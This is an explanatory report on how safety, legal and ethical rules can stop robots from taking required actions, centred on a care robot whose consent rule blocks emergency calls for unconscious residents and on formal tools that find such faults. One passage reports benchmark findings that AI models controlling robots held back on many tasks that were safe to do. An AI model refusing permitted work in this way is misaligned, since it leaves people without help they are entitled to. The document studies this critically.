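# Detecting safety rules that stop robots from taking required actions

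## How safety rules can leave a robot unable to act

Safety, legal and ethical rules for robots that work among people can each be sensible but together forbid something the robot has to be able to do. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype care robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. If the robot finds the resident lying on the floor, it should call emergency support, but a rule meant to protect the resident's autonomy forbids the call unless the resident agrees to it. A resident who has lost consciousness cannot agree, so the robot cannot call for help without breaking that rule.

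The consent rule protects people who do not want help. Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, followed 110 people aged over 90 for a year. Of the 66 who fell, 20 lay on the floor for an hour or more at least once. In 38 of these long lies, the home or institution had an alarm system, and in 37 the person did not use it. Some people could not reach or work their alarms. Others chose not to use them because they wanted to get up by themselves or, in one case, feared a trip to hospital. A robot that called for help over every objection would override such wishes.

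But failing to call for help can lead to serious harm. In the Cambridge study, long lies were associated with serious injuries and later moves into care, although an injury can cause a long lie as well as result from one, and the sample was small. Among older people generally, *Therapy options for those affected by a long lie after a fall* says that about one in eight of those who fall report spending more than an hour on the floor, and it lists dehydration, hypothermia, pneumonia and skin damage among the consequences. Severe cognitive impairment was the only personal characteristic that predicted a long lie in the Cambridge study, so the people who lie on the floor longest are probably also the least able to answer a question about consent.

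### When stopping is not safe

The care robot is an example of embodied AI. Perlo, Robey and Barez (2025), in *Embodied AI*, use the term for systems that can exist in, learn from, reason about and act in the physical world, and contrast them with virtual AI. *Embodied AI in Action* (2026), a report on an engineering congress, defines it for non-specialists as AI that can do something physical. The difference between embodied and virtual AI matters when a system declines to act, because the physical situation facing a robot continues and may get worse by the minute.

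Safety rules that stop a robot from acting are not much of a problem for most robots now at work. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What "Safe Robot" Means*, put the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million and note that most deployed robots are still single-purpose machines for repetitive jobs such as spray-painting cars. When something goes wrong near such a machine, the right response is to switch it off. This works because, as Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, a protective stop removes the power and the machine coasts or brakes to a harmless standstill. Established machine safety standards assume that switching a machine off makes it safe.

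Cutting the power to a walking humanoid is dangerous because the robot falls over, possibly onto someone. Engineers have partial solutions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, lists the standard categories of stop: cut the power at once, brake and then cut the power, or brake and leave the power on. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) draws on the car industry's principle that a self-driving car with a fault should reach a condition of acceptable risk, for instance by pulling over, rather than simply disabling its controls.

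These answers deal with harm that the robot's own body causes when it stops. They help less when a person depends on what the robot was doing. A robot that has moved a patient halfway from a bed to a wheelchair cannot simply freeze, even if it keeps its balance. In *ARC-2*, a company preprint on supervising robots after their release, Eide and Holt (2026) treat withdrawing a robot's authority to act and physically stopping it as separate steps. A robot that stands still and upright beside a resident on the floor has stopped well in engineering terms, but the resident still has no help. *Physical AI* makes the general point that reaching a safe state does not establish that a robot can carry out the rest of its task.

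### Four faults and their repairs

A *rule set* is all the rules a robot must obey at once, whatever their source. A *required action* is something the robot must be able to do in a stated situation, usually by a deadline. The terms used here for problems between rule sets and required actions follow Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, describes a tool they built to search rule sets for faults.

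A rule set is *over-restrictive* if a robot cannot perform a stated required action without breaking a rule. Suppose a care robot must bring water to a resident in bed so that she can take her evening pills, but a rule forbids it to carry liquids near electrical equipment, and the bed has an electric motor. The rules don't contradict each other, because none of them requires the robot to bring the water. The robot can therefore obey them all by leaving the glass in the kitchen, even though the resident then goes without her pills.

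In a *conflict*, obeying one rule makes it impossible to obey another. Feng and colleagues give the example of a robot that helps patients dress. Closing the curtains protects the patient's privacy, but a patient with claustrophobia may insist on keeping them open. If there is a rule for each concern, the robot breaks one whether it opens or closes the curtains. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), which describes the tool, separates conflicts that arise every time a rule applies from those that arise only in particular situations. The situational kind is presumably harder to spot by reading the rules, because they are usually compatible.

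Rule writers often settle such clashes with a *defeater*, an "unless" clause that cancels or replaces what the rule would otherwise require. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a curtain rule with two of them. The robot opens the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed. It then explains why it won't open them, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them anyway. Someone had to decide that distress outweighs modesty, because a logical check can only show that such a decision is missing.

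A rule set is *insufficient* if it still allows a stated harmful behaviour. For example, if the dressing robot has rules about promptness and gentle handling but none about curtains, it can dress a patient in full view of the street without breaking any rule.

The remaining possibility is that the rules are fine but the robot lacks the skill. For example, it may be allowed to hand over the pills but unable to open the bottle. Rachman and colleagues report that mechanical hands are still far less dexterous than human hands, and that the more versatile robots remain glitchy. To an observer, a robot that cannot open the bottle looks much the same as one that is not allowed to carry the water.

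These faults need different repairs, and the wrong repair can do damage. The water rule needs an exception, or the resident needs a closed cup. The curtain conflict needs a decision about which concern comes first, and the insufficient rule set needs another rule. Loosening the safety rules would not help with the pill bottle and might do harm. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends resolving conflicts before looking for over-restriction or insufficiency. If two rules contradict each other in some situation, no behaviour obeys both, so the later analysis leaves out that situation without warning and its result can mislead.

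### Where a block can arise

A block is easiest to find when it is a written rule, because someone can read it. The rule against calling for help without consent is one example.

The task plan, which sits below the rules, sets out the steps the robot intends to take and their order. Calinescu and colleagues describe a candidate design for the same care robot in which the engineers had mistakenly given priority to finishing the current task. The robot carried on fetching ingredients for a meal before it turned to the resident on the floor. In this case the resident agreed to a call and no rule prevented it, but the call still went out after the four-minute limit.

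A planner can also fail to find any plan. In *Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming* (2023), a robot moves around a small grid on which some squares allow no safe move. The planner must find a safe action for every possible position, so it returns no plan until someone adds the assumption that the robot never stands on those squares. The planner can then return a plan, but the assumption doesn't help a robot that ends up on one of them.

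Safety rules are more likely to leave a robot unable to act in a home than in a factory, because people and furniture move about. *The Growing Need for Assistive Robots* (Stefanakos, 2026) describes what happens when a home robot's planner finds no sufficiently safe path. The robot may try another route or ask the person to step aside, and if neither works, it waits. That seems right for a robot delivering pasta, but it would work badly if the person in the way had collapsed in the hallway, because they could not step aside and the robot could wait a long time.

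The lowest level consists of motion commands, the instructions to wheels and joints. Software at this level may brake or change a movement to avoid a collision, even if that departs from the plan. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) describes how an obstacle could block a robot's path and then, once the robot finds a new path, move to block that one. If this keeps happening, the robot never reaches its destination, even though it is right to stop each time.

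Some robots now use a general AI model to make decisions, and the model's refusals are a fourth source of blocks. In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed models single images of robot tasks and asked for a response. On tasks that the reference answers marked as safe to carry out directly, Claude Opus 5.5 held back in 49.2% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 41.7%. These figures count asking a question or adding a condition as holding back, so they overstate outright refusal. Nobody wrote this caution down as a rule, so an inspector who read only the rule set would not find it.

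A block at one level can hide a block at another. Even without the consent rule, the robot would make the call too late if it still fetched the pasta first.

### Why safety checks miss the fault

Safety checks usually test whether something forbidden can happen, such as the robot hitting someone or spilling boiling water. A robot that never moves passes every check of this form. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* notes that a controller that is only safe would be trivial to design. Engineers use the word *liveness* for the guarantee that the robot eventually does what it is supposed to do. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) observed that liveness had received comparatively little attention in robot planning and learning-based control, while interest in safety was growing.

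Cui and colleagues calculated the benchmark scores of a hypothetical system that ignores the picture and refuses every task. It never accepts a harmful request or omits a needed precaution, so its error rates for both are 0%. Its error rate for needless restriction, the third that the benchmark measures, is 100%. Its accuracy is also low, because refusal is the right kind of response to only 25.5% of the single-image tasks. A benchmark that counted only unsafe errors would have rated this useless system at least as safe as any real model.

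Safety engineers already recognize that inaction can be a hazard. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020), a set of slides, describes a method called STPA in which analysts ask whether giving each command in a system causes a hazard, and whether *not* giving it does. They also ask about commands that come too early or too late, or stop too soon. Analysts who applied STPA to the care robot would very likely identify a missing emergency call as dangerous. But the method does not by itself determine whether a few dozen rules, written by lawyers, clinicians and engineers at different times, jointly make the call impossible.

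To detect safety rules that block required actions, the people checking the robot need a list of those actions as well as the list of forbidden things. Each entry gives the action, the situation that requires it, and the deadline. An entry for a care robot might read, "If a resident is on the floor and does not respond, call emergency support within four minutes." The checkers then determine whether the robot has any way to do this while obeying every rule.

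The situation and the deadline are easy to leave out, and the check is much weaker without them. "The robot can call for help" is true of the care robot under its original rules, because it can call for a resident who agrees. The check reveals the block only when the entry specifies a resident who does not respond. Without a deadline, the robot that finishes its errand first would also pass. Even a careful list can reveal blocks only to actions that somebody thought to include.

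The cases below start with written rules, first for the care robot and then for nine other rule sets, and continue through task specifications to the software that filters motion commands. Driverless taxis that stopped at dark traffic lights are an example from public roads, and robots run by AI models raise the problem of telling a refusal from an inability. The last two cases come wholly or partly from outside robotics. One is a hospital alert that delayed treatment patients needed, and the other is the acceptance criteria already used in medicine and device engineering, some of which might carry over to a care robot.

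## A care robot forbidden to call for help for an unresponsive person

The care robot with the consent rule comes from a research project called ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction). The robot is a TIAGo, PAL Robotics' mobile robot with an arm. According to Calinescu and colleagues, potential users and their carers at the ACE Alzheimer Center Barcelona helped define its two jobs. It helps the user cook a simple pasta dish, and it calls emergency support if it finds the user on the floor or there is a fire.

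The real-world tests that Stefanakos describes covered moving between rooms and fetching objects safely. The emergency-call fault is in three sample rules that Calinescu and colleagues use to illustrate their method, so it is hypothetical and did not cause an accident.

### Where the consent rule came from

The engineering process that Calinescu and colleagues propose starts from a list of what the robot can sense and do. ALMI's list included spotting a person on the floor and calling for support. Another ability, checking whether the person agrees to the call, then came from general ethical frameworks for AI.

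A principle such as respect for autonomy is too vague for a robot to follow, so the people writing the rules choose a *proxy* for it that the robot can observe. For autonomy they chose the person's assent, which ALMI detects through voice recognition. They took lack of assent to mean that the person wants to be left alone, which works for someone who says no. But the choice of proxy was flawed before anyone wrote a rule, because silence also counts as lack of assent and an unconscious person has not expressed any wish.

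### The rule language

ALMI's rules are written in SLEEC, a language named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns it covers. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) define the language in full in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*. They developed its wording with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists, who strongly preferred it to the "if-then-else" of programming.

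A SLEEC rule has the form "when *trigger* then *response*". The trigger is an *event*, something that happens at an instant, such as `HumanOnFloor`. The response is usually an event too, such as `CallEmergencySupport`. Rules can also refer to *measures*, which are values the robot can look up at any time, such as `humanAssents`, which is true or false. The word "within" sets a deadline, "otherwise" gives a fallback if the robot misses the deadline, and "unless" introduces an exception, called a defeater. A response can also be a ban on an event. Every ban must have a time limit so that a single trigger can't disable an action permanently.

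In plain English, the three sample rules are:

- **R1.** At meal time, the robot tells the user within 10 minutes, unless the user is occupied, in which case it reminds them later.
- **R2.** When the smoke alarm sounds, the robot calls emergency support within 2 minutes.
- **R3.** When a person is on the floor, the robot calls emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call for 4 minutes.

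Logicians often treat "A unless B" as "A or B", but *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* points out that this reading leads to inconsistencies when a rule has several defeaters. It would also give odd results with only one defeater. A robot that called for help despite the person's refusal would satisfy "call, unless the person does not assent", because both halves would be true and "or" needs only one. In SLEEC, a defeater whose condition is true replaces the original response. If several are true, the last one applies.

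Feng and colleagues make this explicit by rewriting a rule that has a defeater as separate rules without one. R3 becomes:

- **R3a.** When `HumanOnFloor` and `humanAssents`, then `CallEmergencySupport` within 4 minutes.
- **R3b.** When `HumanOnFloor` and not `humanAssents`, then not `CallEmergencySupport` within 4 minutes.

R3b is the part that stops the robot from calling for someone who is unconscious.

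### The test for over-restriction

The test works on traces, which Feng and colleagues define as finite, ordered lists of moments. Each moment has a time, the set of events at that time, and a value for every measure. A trace obeys a rule if the right response follows whenever the trigger occurs while the rule's conditions are true.

Under this definition, time limits include both ends, so R3b forbids calls up to and including the four-minute mark. Only the conditions at the moment of the trigger count, so if the person on the floor hesitates and then agrees a minute later, the ban still runs for its full four minutes.

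L(Rules) is the set of all traces that obey every rule in the rule set. The other ingredient is a purpose, *p*, which states a required action formally. For the fallen resident it reads:

`exists HumanOnFloor and not humanAssents while CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes`

L(*p*) is the set of traces in which this happens. A trace in which nobody falls obeys R3, because R3 never applies, but it is not in L(*p*). The word "exists" prevents the check from succeeding on such a trace.

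The rule set is over-restrictive for *p* exactly when the two sets have no trace in common:

L(Rules) ∩ L(*p*) = ∅

To test for insufficiency, the checkers replace the purpose with a harmful behaviour, which Feng and colleagues call a *concern*. In this test, a shared trace means there is a fault.

For ALMI, every trace in L(*p*) has a person on the floor who does not assent, followed by a call within four minutes. R3b forbids a call throughout that period, so no trace in L(*p*) obeys the rules, and the rules are over-restrictive for this purpose. As with the rule about carrying water, the rules do not conflict, because none of them requires the call.

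Calinescu and colleagues write that there is no feasible trace in which the robot calls emergency services for an unresponsive person on the floor. This is strictly true only within the four-minute limit, which they omit here, because the ban in R3b expires and a call after five minutes breaks no rule.

### Finding the clause at fault

Someone could find this fault by reading R3 carefully, but a rule set with dozens of rules and defeaters is much harder to check by eye. Feng and colleagues therefore use a satisfiability checker, a program that searches for values that make a set of logical statements true together.

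Their translation turns each kind of event into a collection of objects, each with a time attached. A rule becomes a statement about every object of some kind, and a purpose becomes a statement that at least one such object exists. Simplified, with *f* for the time of a fall and *c* for the time of a call, in minutes, the two key statements are:

- **R3b:** for every *f* without assent, there is no *c* such that *f* ≤ *c* ≤ *f* + 4.
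- ***p*:** for some *f* without assent, there is a *c* such that *f* ≤ *c* ≤ *f* + 4.

If the checker finds values that work, they describe a permitted trace, and the people writing the rules can read off what the robot could do. If it proves that no values work, the statements are unsatisfiable and the rule set is over-restrictive. In that case the proof also contains the reason. For R3 it runs roughly as follows:

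1. The purpose supplies a fall. Let it happen at time 0, with `humanAssents` false.
2. The purpose also supplies a call at some time *c* between 0 and 4 minutes.
3. R3b covers every fall, so it covers this one.
4. A measure can have only one value at any moment, so `humanAssents` is false for R3b as well, and R3b rules out every call between 0 and 4 minutes.
5. The call at time *c* is one of those calls, which is a contradiction.

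The tool works backwards from the contradiction and highlights only the parts of the rules that the contradiction depends on. Here those are the trigger `HumanOnFloor`, the condition "not `humanAssents`", the banned call and the four-minute limit. The proof does not use R1, R2 or R3a. The highlighted parts are the natural places to look for a repair, and the eventual repair of R3 changes two of them, the condition and the time limit.

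If two rules each blocked the call on their own, however, a single proof could use only one of them. The check therefore needs to run again after each repair.

Another example from Feng and colleagues shows why a program is useful. One rule requires a robot to call support within 10 minutes of a person's fall, and another requires it to leave the person within 15 minutes of calling. The robot is meant to stay for at least 30 minutes after the fall. Each rule looks harmless alone, but together they require the robot to leave within 25 minutes of the fall. To find this conflict themselves, reviewers would have to notice that the second time limit starts when the robot calls support, and then add the two limits.

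A diagnosis also has to be easy to read. When an earlier version of the tool reported a conflict, it listed the value of every measure at every moment. For a conflict in ALMI's rules, it listed 15 measures, but the people resolving the conflict used only three. The version in *LEGOS-SLEEC* shows only those three. Four practitioners tried both versions, and each worked faster with the new one. This is weak evidence because each person used the two versions on different rule sets. On the ALMI conflict, a doctor using the old version was faster than either of the two people using the new one.

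The verdict also depends on the checking software being correct. In *Solving Set Constraints with Comprehensions and Bounded Quantifiers* (2025), researchers compared results with those of a second checker, cvc5. Some answers differed, which led them to a bug in the handling of names. For a rule about emergency calls, using a second checker seems to be a precaution that takes little effort.

### How the wording of a purpose changes the answer

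The test succeeds if there is even one permitted trace, including a convenient one. Small changes to the purpose can therefore hide the block. The table shows what happens to R3 under different wordings and under a shorter ban.

| Length of ban in R3 | Purpose: a person is on the floor and... | Is there a permitted trace? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | does not assent, and the robot calls within 4 minutes | No | None |
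| 4 minutes | does not assent, and the robot calls within 5 minutes | Yes | The robot calls after 4½ minutes |
| 4 minutes | the robot calls within 4 minutes | Yes | The person assents and the robot calls after 1 minute |
| 3 minutes | does not assent, and the robot calls within 4 minutes | Yes | The robot calls after 3½ minutes |

The five-minute purpose passes because the robot can wait for the ban to run out. The check cannot show whether that delay is medically safe, so rule writers should base the deadline in a purpose on how long the person can safely wait. If they copy the deadline from the rules or pick a round number, the result is little evidence of whether help would come in time.

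Even the five-minute result relies on there being a trace in which ALMI's fall detector reports `HumanOnFloor` only once, which is enough for the check to pass. In Feng and colleagues' definition, a rule applies afresh every time its trigger occurs. If the detector reported the fall once a minute for as long as the person lay there, each report would start another four-minute ban, and the robot could never call.

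Without "does not assent", the purpose passes because the checker can use a person who says yes. The result would not show the rule writers that the check had skipped the difficult case, a person who does not assent.

The last row matters because Calinescu and colleagues give two lengths for the ban, four minutes in their table of rules and three minutes in their prose. This looks like a slip, but the result depends on which length is used. With a three-minute ban, the robot has a minute left to call, so the rules are no longer over-restrictive for the four-minute purpose.

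One way to write better purposes is to go through the rule set and, for every "unless", add a version of the required action in which that exception applies. For R3, this almost automatically produces the case of a person who does not assent. It would not produce situations that no rule mentions, but purposes drawn from the system's functional goals might. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) write down human values as goals alongside the functional goals before they derive any rules, and they try this on a network of body sensors for patients.

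A purpose can also use only the terms defined in the rule set. The original ALMI rules have no measure for whether the person is responsive, so the closest the purpose can get to "is unconscious" is "does not assent", which also covers people who have refused. Deleting the ban in response to the failed check would fix the over-restriction, but it would also remove all protection for people who refuse.

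Passing the test shows only that the robot may act. To find out whether the rules require it to act, the checkers can express the failure as a concern in which a person is on the floor and does not respond, and the robot does not call for help within four minutes. If any permitted trace contains this, the rules leave the robot free not to call. Each required action probably needs both checks. Neither check shows that the robot can succeed no matter what people or its surroundings do, which is a stronger requirement.

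Feng and colleagues examined nine rule sets and found no over-restriction in ALMI's fuller set of 39 rules. Those rules therefore allowed every purpose the researchers checked, but the result does not show whether getting help for an unresponsive person was one of them.

### The clash with the smoke-alarm rule

R3 also conflicts with R2. Suppose a person falls at time 0 and does not assent, so R3 bans calls until minute 4. If the smoke alarm sounds at minute 1, R2 requires a call by minute 3, and the robot cannot obey both rules.

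More generally, if the alarm sounds *s* minutes after the fall, the robot must call between *s* and *s* + 2. The ban covers that whole period when *s* is between 0 and 2. If the alarm sounds at minute 3, the robot can obey both rules by waiting until just after minute 4 and calling before the deadline at minute 5. With the three-minute ban in the prose of Calinescu and colleagues, the clash would be unavoidable only for alarms in the first minute.

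Unlike the over-restriction, this is a conflict between two rules, and software can detect it without a written purpose. Getir Yaman and colleagues find such conflicts by treating each rule as a process that runs over time. They run two rules side by side and require them to agree on the events they share. In this example, at minute 3, R2 prohibits any more time from passing without a call, and R3 prohibits a call until its ban ends. The combined process cannot continue, and the software reports the sequence of events that led to this point.

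This method compares rules two at a time. It would not find the over-restriction, because no second rule requires the robot to call for help when a person is unresponsive.

The alarm can also sound before the fall. If the robot delays calling, a fall a minute later can block the call for the rest of the two minutes. The robot can avoid this by calling as soon as it hears the alarm. When the fall comes first, calling immediately doesn't help, because the ban has already begun when the alarm sounds.

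### The repaired rule

Calinescu and colleagues fix both faults with a revised rule, R3′. The robot must still call for help within four minutes of finding a person on the floor. The exception now forbids the call only if the person is responsive and does not assent, and the ban lasts one minute instead of four.

With the narrower exception, the main part of the rule covers an unconscious person, so the robot is both allowed and required to call for help. If Calinescu and colleagues had changed only the time limit, the rules would still have passed the over-restriction test. The robot could have called for a non-assenting person after two minutes, so at least one permitted trace would have met the four-minute purpose. But no rule would have required it to call once the ban ended, so it could also have left an unconscious person on the floor.

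The shorter ban also fixes the smoke-alarm conflict whenever the alarm follows the fall. The conflict remains if the alarm sounds between one and two minutes before the fall, the robot has not yet called, and the person is awake and refuses. The one-minute ban then covers all the time left to call under R2, so R2 and R3′ still conflict by the definition that Getir Yaman and colleagues use. In practice, designing the robot to call promptly when there is smoke should be enough.

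People who refuse help lose some protection under R3′, which lets the robot call little more than a minute after a refusal, while R3 made it wait four minutes. Some people in the Cambridge study of falls wanted to get up by themselves, and a minute gives them little time to do so. The four-minute ban could instead have been kept for responsive people, with an exception for smoke. That seems better to the extent that the ban exists to protect a considered refusal, although it makes the rule longer.

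The repair needs a new measure, `userResponsive`, so the robot must be able to tell whether the person is responding. Calinescu and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask "Are you okay?" and use deep-learning perception to check for a response. Much of the difficulty then lies in detecting the response rather than writing the rule. If the robot mistakes a voice on the television for an answer, it treats an unconscious person as someone refusing help. If it misses a quiet "no", it calls an ambulance for someone who didn't want one. For an emergency call, the first mistake is usually much worse, so the robot should probably count doubtful answers as no response.

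Timing is also a problem. In SLEEC, a measure is a query that always has an immediate answer, but asking a question and waiting for a reply takes time, perhaps half a minute for an older person in pain. R3′ does not specify how long the robot should wait or whether the four minutes start before or after the question, so somebody has to decide both. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge the more general problem that consent and sensor readings change on very different timescales.

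R3′ checks its conditions only when it is triggered, so it can also miss a person who gets worse later. Suppose a resident falls, says "no, leave me", and loses consciousness two minutes later. The ban has ended by then, so the robot may call for help. But because the exception applied when the robot detected the fall, nothing requires it to call unless the detector reports the fall again. A separate rule triggered when a person on the floor stops responding would close this gap.

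R3′ makes no provision for people who can speak but cannot make a decision. A resident with dementia who answers the robot with confused words is responsive and has not assented, so R3′ treats the answer as a refusal. This is a serious limitation for a robot whose intended users have cognitive impairments, particularly since severe impairment predicted a long time on the floor in the Cambridge study.

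### How the repair can get lost

A corrected rule helps only if the robot's software follows it. Calinescu and colleagues propose enforcing the rules with *guardrails*, software that monitors the robot's decisions while it runs and blocks those that break a rule. They write that the guardrail for R3′ prevents the emergency call unless `humanAssents` holds or something with higher priority applies, such as a smoke alarm.

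Taken literally, this description brings back the original fault, because an unconscious person does not assent and the guardrail therefore blocks the call. The description omits `userResponsive`. It also omits the one-minute limit, so the block would never expire, which would make it worse than R3. However, the priority for smoke alarms would close the remaining gap between R2 and R3′, although that priority does not appear in the written rules.

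The sentence may be a loose summary, since the paper does not include guardrail code, but an engineer working from it could build the wrong guardrail. The examples of training data in the same passage have a similar gap, since they include falls with and without the user's assent but do not mention falls in which the user cannot respond.

Guardrails are separate from the rest of the robot's software, so engineers can update them without retraining the robot, for example when a consent policy changes. But an update can also reintroduce the block on calling for help long after the rule set has passed its checks. A simple precaution would be to turn the purpose that exposed the fault into a permanent test. After every update, the engineers would simulate a fall in which the person says nothing and confirm that the robot calls for help within four minutes.

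### Checking the robot's design

Even if the rules are right, the robot can still act too late. To catch this, Getir Yaman and colleagues compare a model of the robot's design with each rule. The engineers draw the design in RoboChart, a diagram language for robot control software. The diagram shows the states the robot can be in, what makes it move from one to another, and how long things take. Software then translates the diagram and the rule into *tock-CSP*, a mathematical notation for describing processes over time. Each "tock" marks one unit of time.

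The design conforms to a rule if the rule allows every trace the design can produce, ignoring events the rule doesn't mention. This is much stricter than the test for over-restriction, which needs only one good trace. If the design can produce a trace that breaks the rule, it fails, and the software reports that trace as a counterexample.

In the faulty ALMI design described earlier, the robot finished its current task before it dealt with an emergency. In the counterexample from Calinescu and colleagues, it is meal time, the user is not busy, and the robot tells the user and goes to fetch the ingredients. Then it detects a person on the floor. Three tocks, of one minute each, pass before it abandons the ingredients, and two more pass before it establishes that the person assents and makes the call. The call comes after five minutes, but R3 allows only four.

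Checking the rules alone would not have revealed this fault, because R3 required the call. The counterexample also shows how the robot used the time. If it needs two minutes between dropping its task and making the call, it has to drop the task within two minutes of the fall. The two-minute gap before the call also deserves examination, because it is not obvious why the robot needs it.

*Toolkit for specification, validation and verification* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) presents software that runs these checks and demonstrates it on an ALMI design model and three rules. The lawyers and ethicists who helped write the rules can find the output hard to understand. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) describes an attempt to have a language model explain it to them. Large designs can also have more possible states than the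 checking software can handle.

A failed check does not show whether the design or the rule needs to change. In an example from Getir Yaman and colleagues, a firefighting drone sounds its alarm near a person. One second later its battery becomes critical, and it flies home. The check reports a violation because a rule forbids the drone from returning for five minutes after an alarm, in case the noise disturbs the people operating it. Changing the design to comply would keep the drone out with a critical battery, so adding an exception to the rule seems more sensible.

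The opposite error is more dangerous for ALMI. A design that never calls for help for an unconscious resident conforms to the original R3, because R3 forbids the call for four minutes and requires nothing afterwards. Checking the design against this faulty rule would have given the engineers a formal proof that the robot was behaving correctly. The same design fails against R3′. In the counterexample, a person is on the floor and doesn't respond, and five tocks pass without a call. A robot whose camera never detects the fall would still pass, since none of these rules applies until `HumanOnFloor` occurs.

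## Nine rule sets checked with the people who wrote them

Calinescu and colleagues devised the emergency-call fault to illustrate a method, so it doesn't show how often people write rule sets that block required actions. Some evidence comes from Feng and colleagues, who checked 233 rules for nine real systems and found two over-restrictions, both in a system that monitors a driver's attention. The opposite fault, in which the rules allow something harmful, was far more common.

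### How the study worked

Eight people wrote the rules: an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. Between two and five of them worked on each system, always including someone with technical training and someone without. They then met to review the rules by hand and agree on a version. After that, the researchers who had built the checker ran it in one session with the writers of each rule set. The checker took less than a minute per rule set on a laptop.

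The rule writers judged whether each reported fault was relevant or spurious. They rejected six, all reports that the rules allowed a supposedly harmful behaviour, which Feng and colleagues attribute to overly general descriptions of the behaviour. Some decisions took long discussion, such as whether it is bad to let patients disconnect the sensors that track their health. Because the writers reviewed only reported faults, we can't tell from their judgements how many the checker missed. The method is known to overlook some conflicts that arise only through obligations triggered later.

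Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the writers were also co-authors of the paper, and explain that they kept the method's developers separate from the rule writers. They also acknowledge that the writers' favourable opinion of the tool might be biased, that nine systems is a small number, and that they ran no controlled comparison. The nine rule sets are not independent samples, because the same eight people wrote all of them.

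### What the checker found

The table gives the faults that the writers confirmed as relevant. A redundant rule is one that adds nothing to the others.

| System | Purpose of the system | Stage | Rules | Conflicts | Redundant rules | Insufficiencies | Over-restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI | Care at home | Deployed | 39 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ASPEN | Finding and treating tree diseases | Design | 15 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
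| AutoCar | Self-driving that gives way to emergency vehicles | Design | 19 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| BSN | Monitoring patients with body sensors | Prototype | 29 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| CSI-Cobot | Safe use of factory robot arms | Prototype | 20 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| DAISY | Directing patients through emergency triage | Prototype | 26 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| DPA | Checking data-processing agreements | Design | 26 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
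| DressAssist | Helping people dress | Prototype | 31 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| SafeSCAD | Keeping drivers attentive | Prototype | 28 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | | | 233 | 20 | 8 | 38 | 2 |

All 20 conflicts arise only in particular situations. The checker found no rule that conflicted with others every time it applied, and Feng and colleagues attribute this to the manual review.

The confirmed faults add up to 68, but the paper's abstract gives 62. Its table of repairs covers 63, with four fewer faults for AutoCar and one fewer for DressAssist. *LEGOS-SLEEC*, which also describes 233 rules by eight people, reports 40 faults. The totals are therefore uncertain, but the 2024 paper's text and table both give two over-restrictions.

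### The driver-attention system

SafeSCAD is for cars that share the driving with a person. According to the University of Toronto's description, a neural network uses data from an eye-tracking camera and wearable heart-rate and skin-response sensors to predict how the driver would take over control. When the driver seems inattentive, the system can flash a light, make a sound, or vibrate the seat or steering wheel. Its designers had to balance the risk from an inattentive driver against the nuisance of constant alerts.

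Feng and colleagues report that the rules stopped the system from achieving two of its main purposes, but they do not say which two. As an invented example of how this could happen, suppose a rule limits nuisance by banning a second alarm for 30 seconds after the first, but a purpose requires a second alarm within 10 seconds if the driver is still looking away. If the driver keeps looking away after the first alarm, no trace satisfies both. Limiting the ban to drivers who have looked back at the road would remove the conflict and still spare attentive drivers the noise.

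In the real case, the writers resolved both over-restrictions by refining and merging rules. Feng and colleagues describe the fix as trivial once the tool had identified the clauses responsible.

A lack of exceptions can't fully explain SafeSCAD's faults. SafeSCAD has only three defeaters for its 28 rules, the fewest of the nine systems, and by far the most conflicts. But BSN and DPA have only four defeaters each, and neither has any conflicts or over-restrictions.

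### Why there were so few over-restrictions

Feng and colleagues say they found a modest number of faults overall because many of the systems already existed and their developers had fixed earlier problems, and because the writers had reviewed the rules by hand. Both reasons probably apply to over-restriction, but they also apply to insufficiency, and 38 insufficiencies remained. The three systems still at the design stage had no over-restrictions either, which counts slightly against the systems' maturity as the explanation.

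The tests are lopsided because one permitted trace is enough either to show that a rule set is insufficient or to show that it isn't over-restrictive. Vague wording therefore makes a harmful behaviour easy to find and a purpose easy to satisfy.

AutoCar's purposes were indeed easy to satisfy. The University of Toronto keeps a public repository with two versions of each rule set, one from before the check and one from after it. The University of Toronto's *AutoCar* page lists eight purposes, one of which is about letting emergency vehicles through:

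`exists MakeSpace while PriorityVehicleNearby`

This purpose requires only one possible moment at which the car makes space while a priority vehicle is nearby. It doesn't cover situations in which making space is difficult. The rule about giving way has an exception for any risk level above "low", when the car doesn't have to change lanes or make space. The purpose would pass the check even if the car never moved aside on a busy road.

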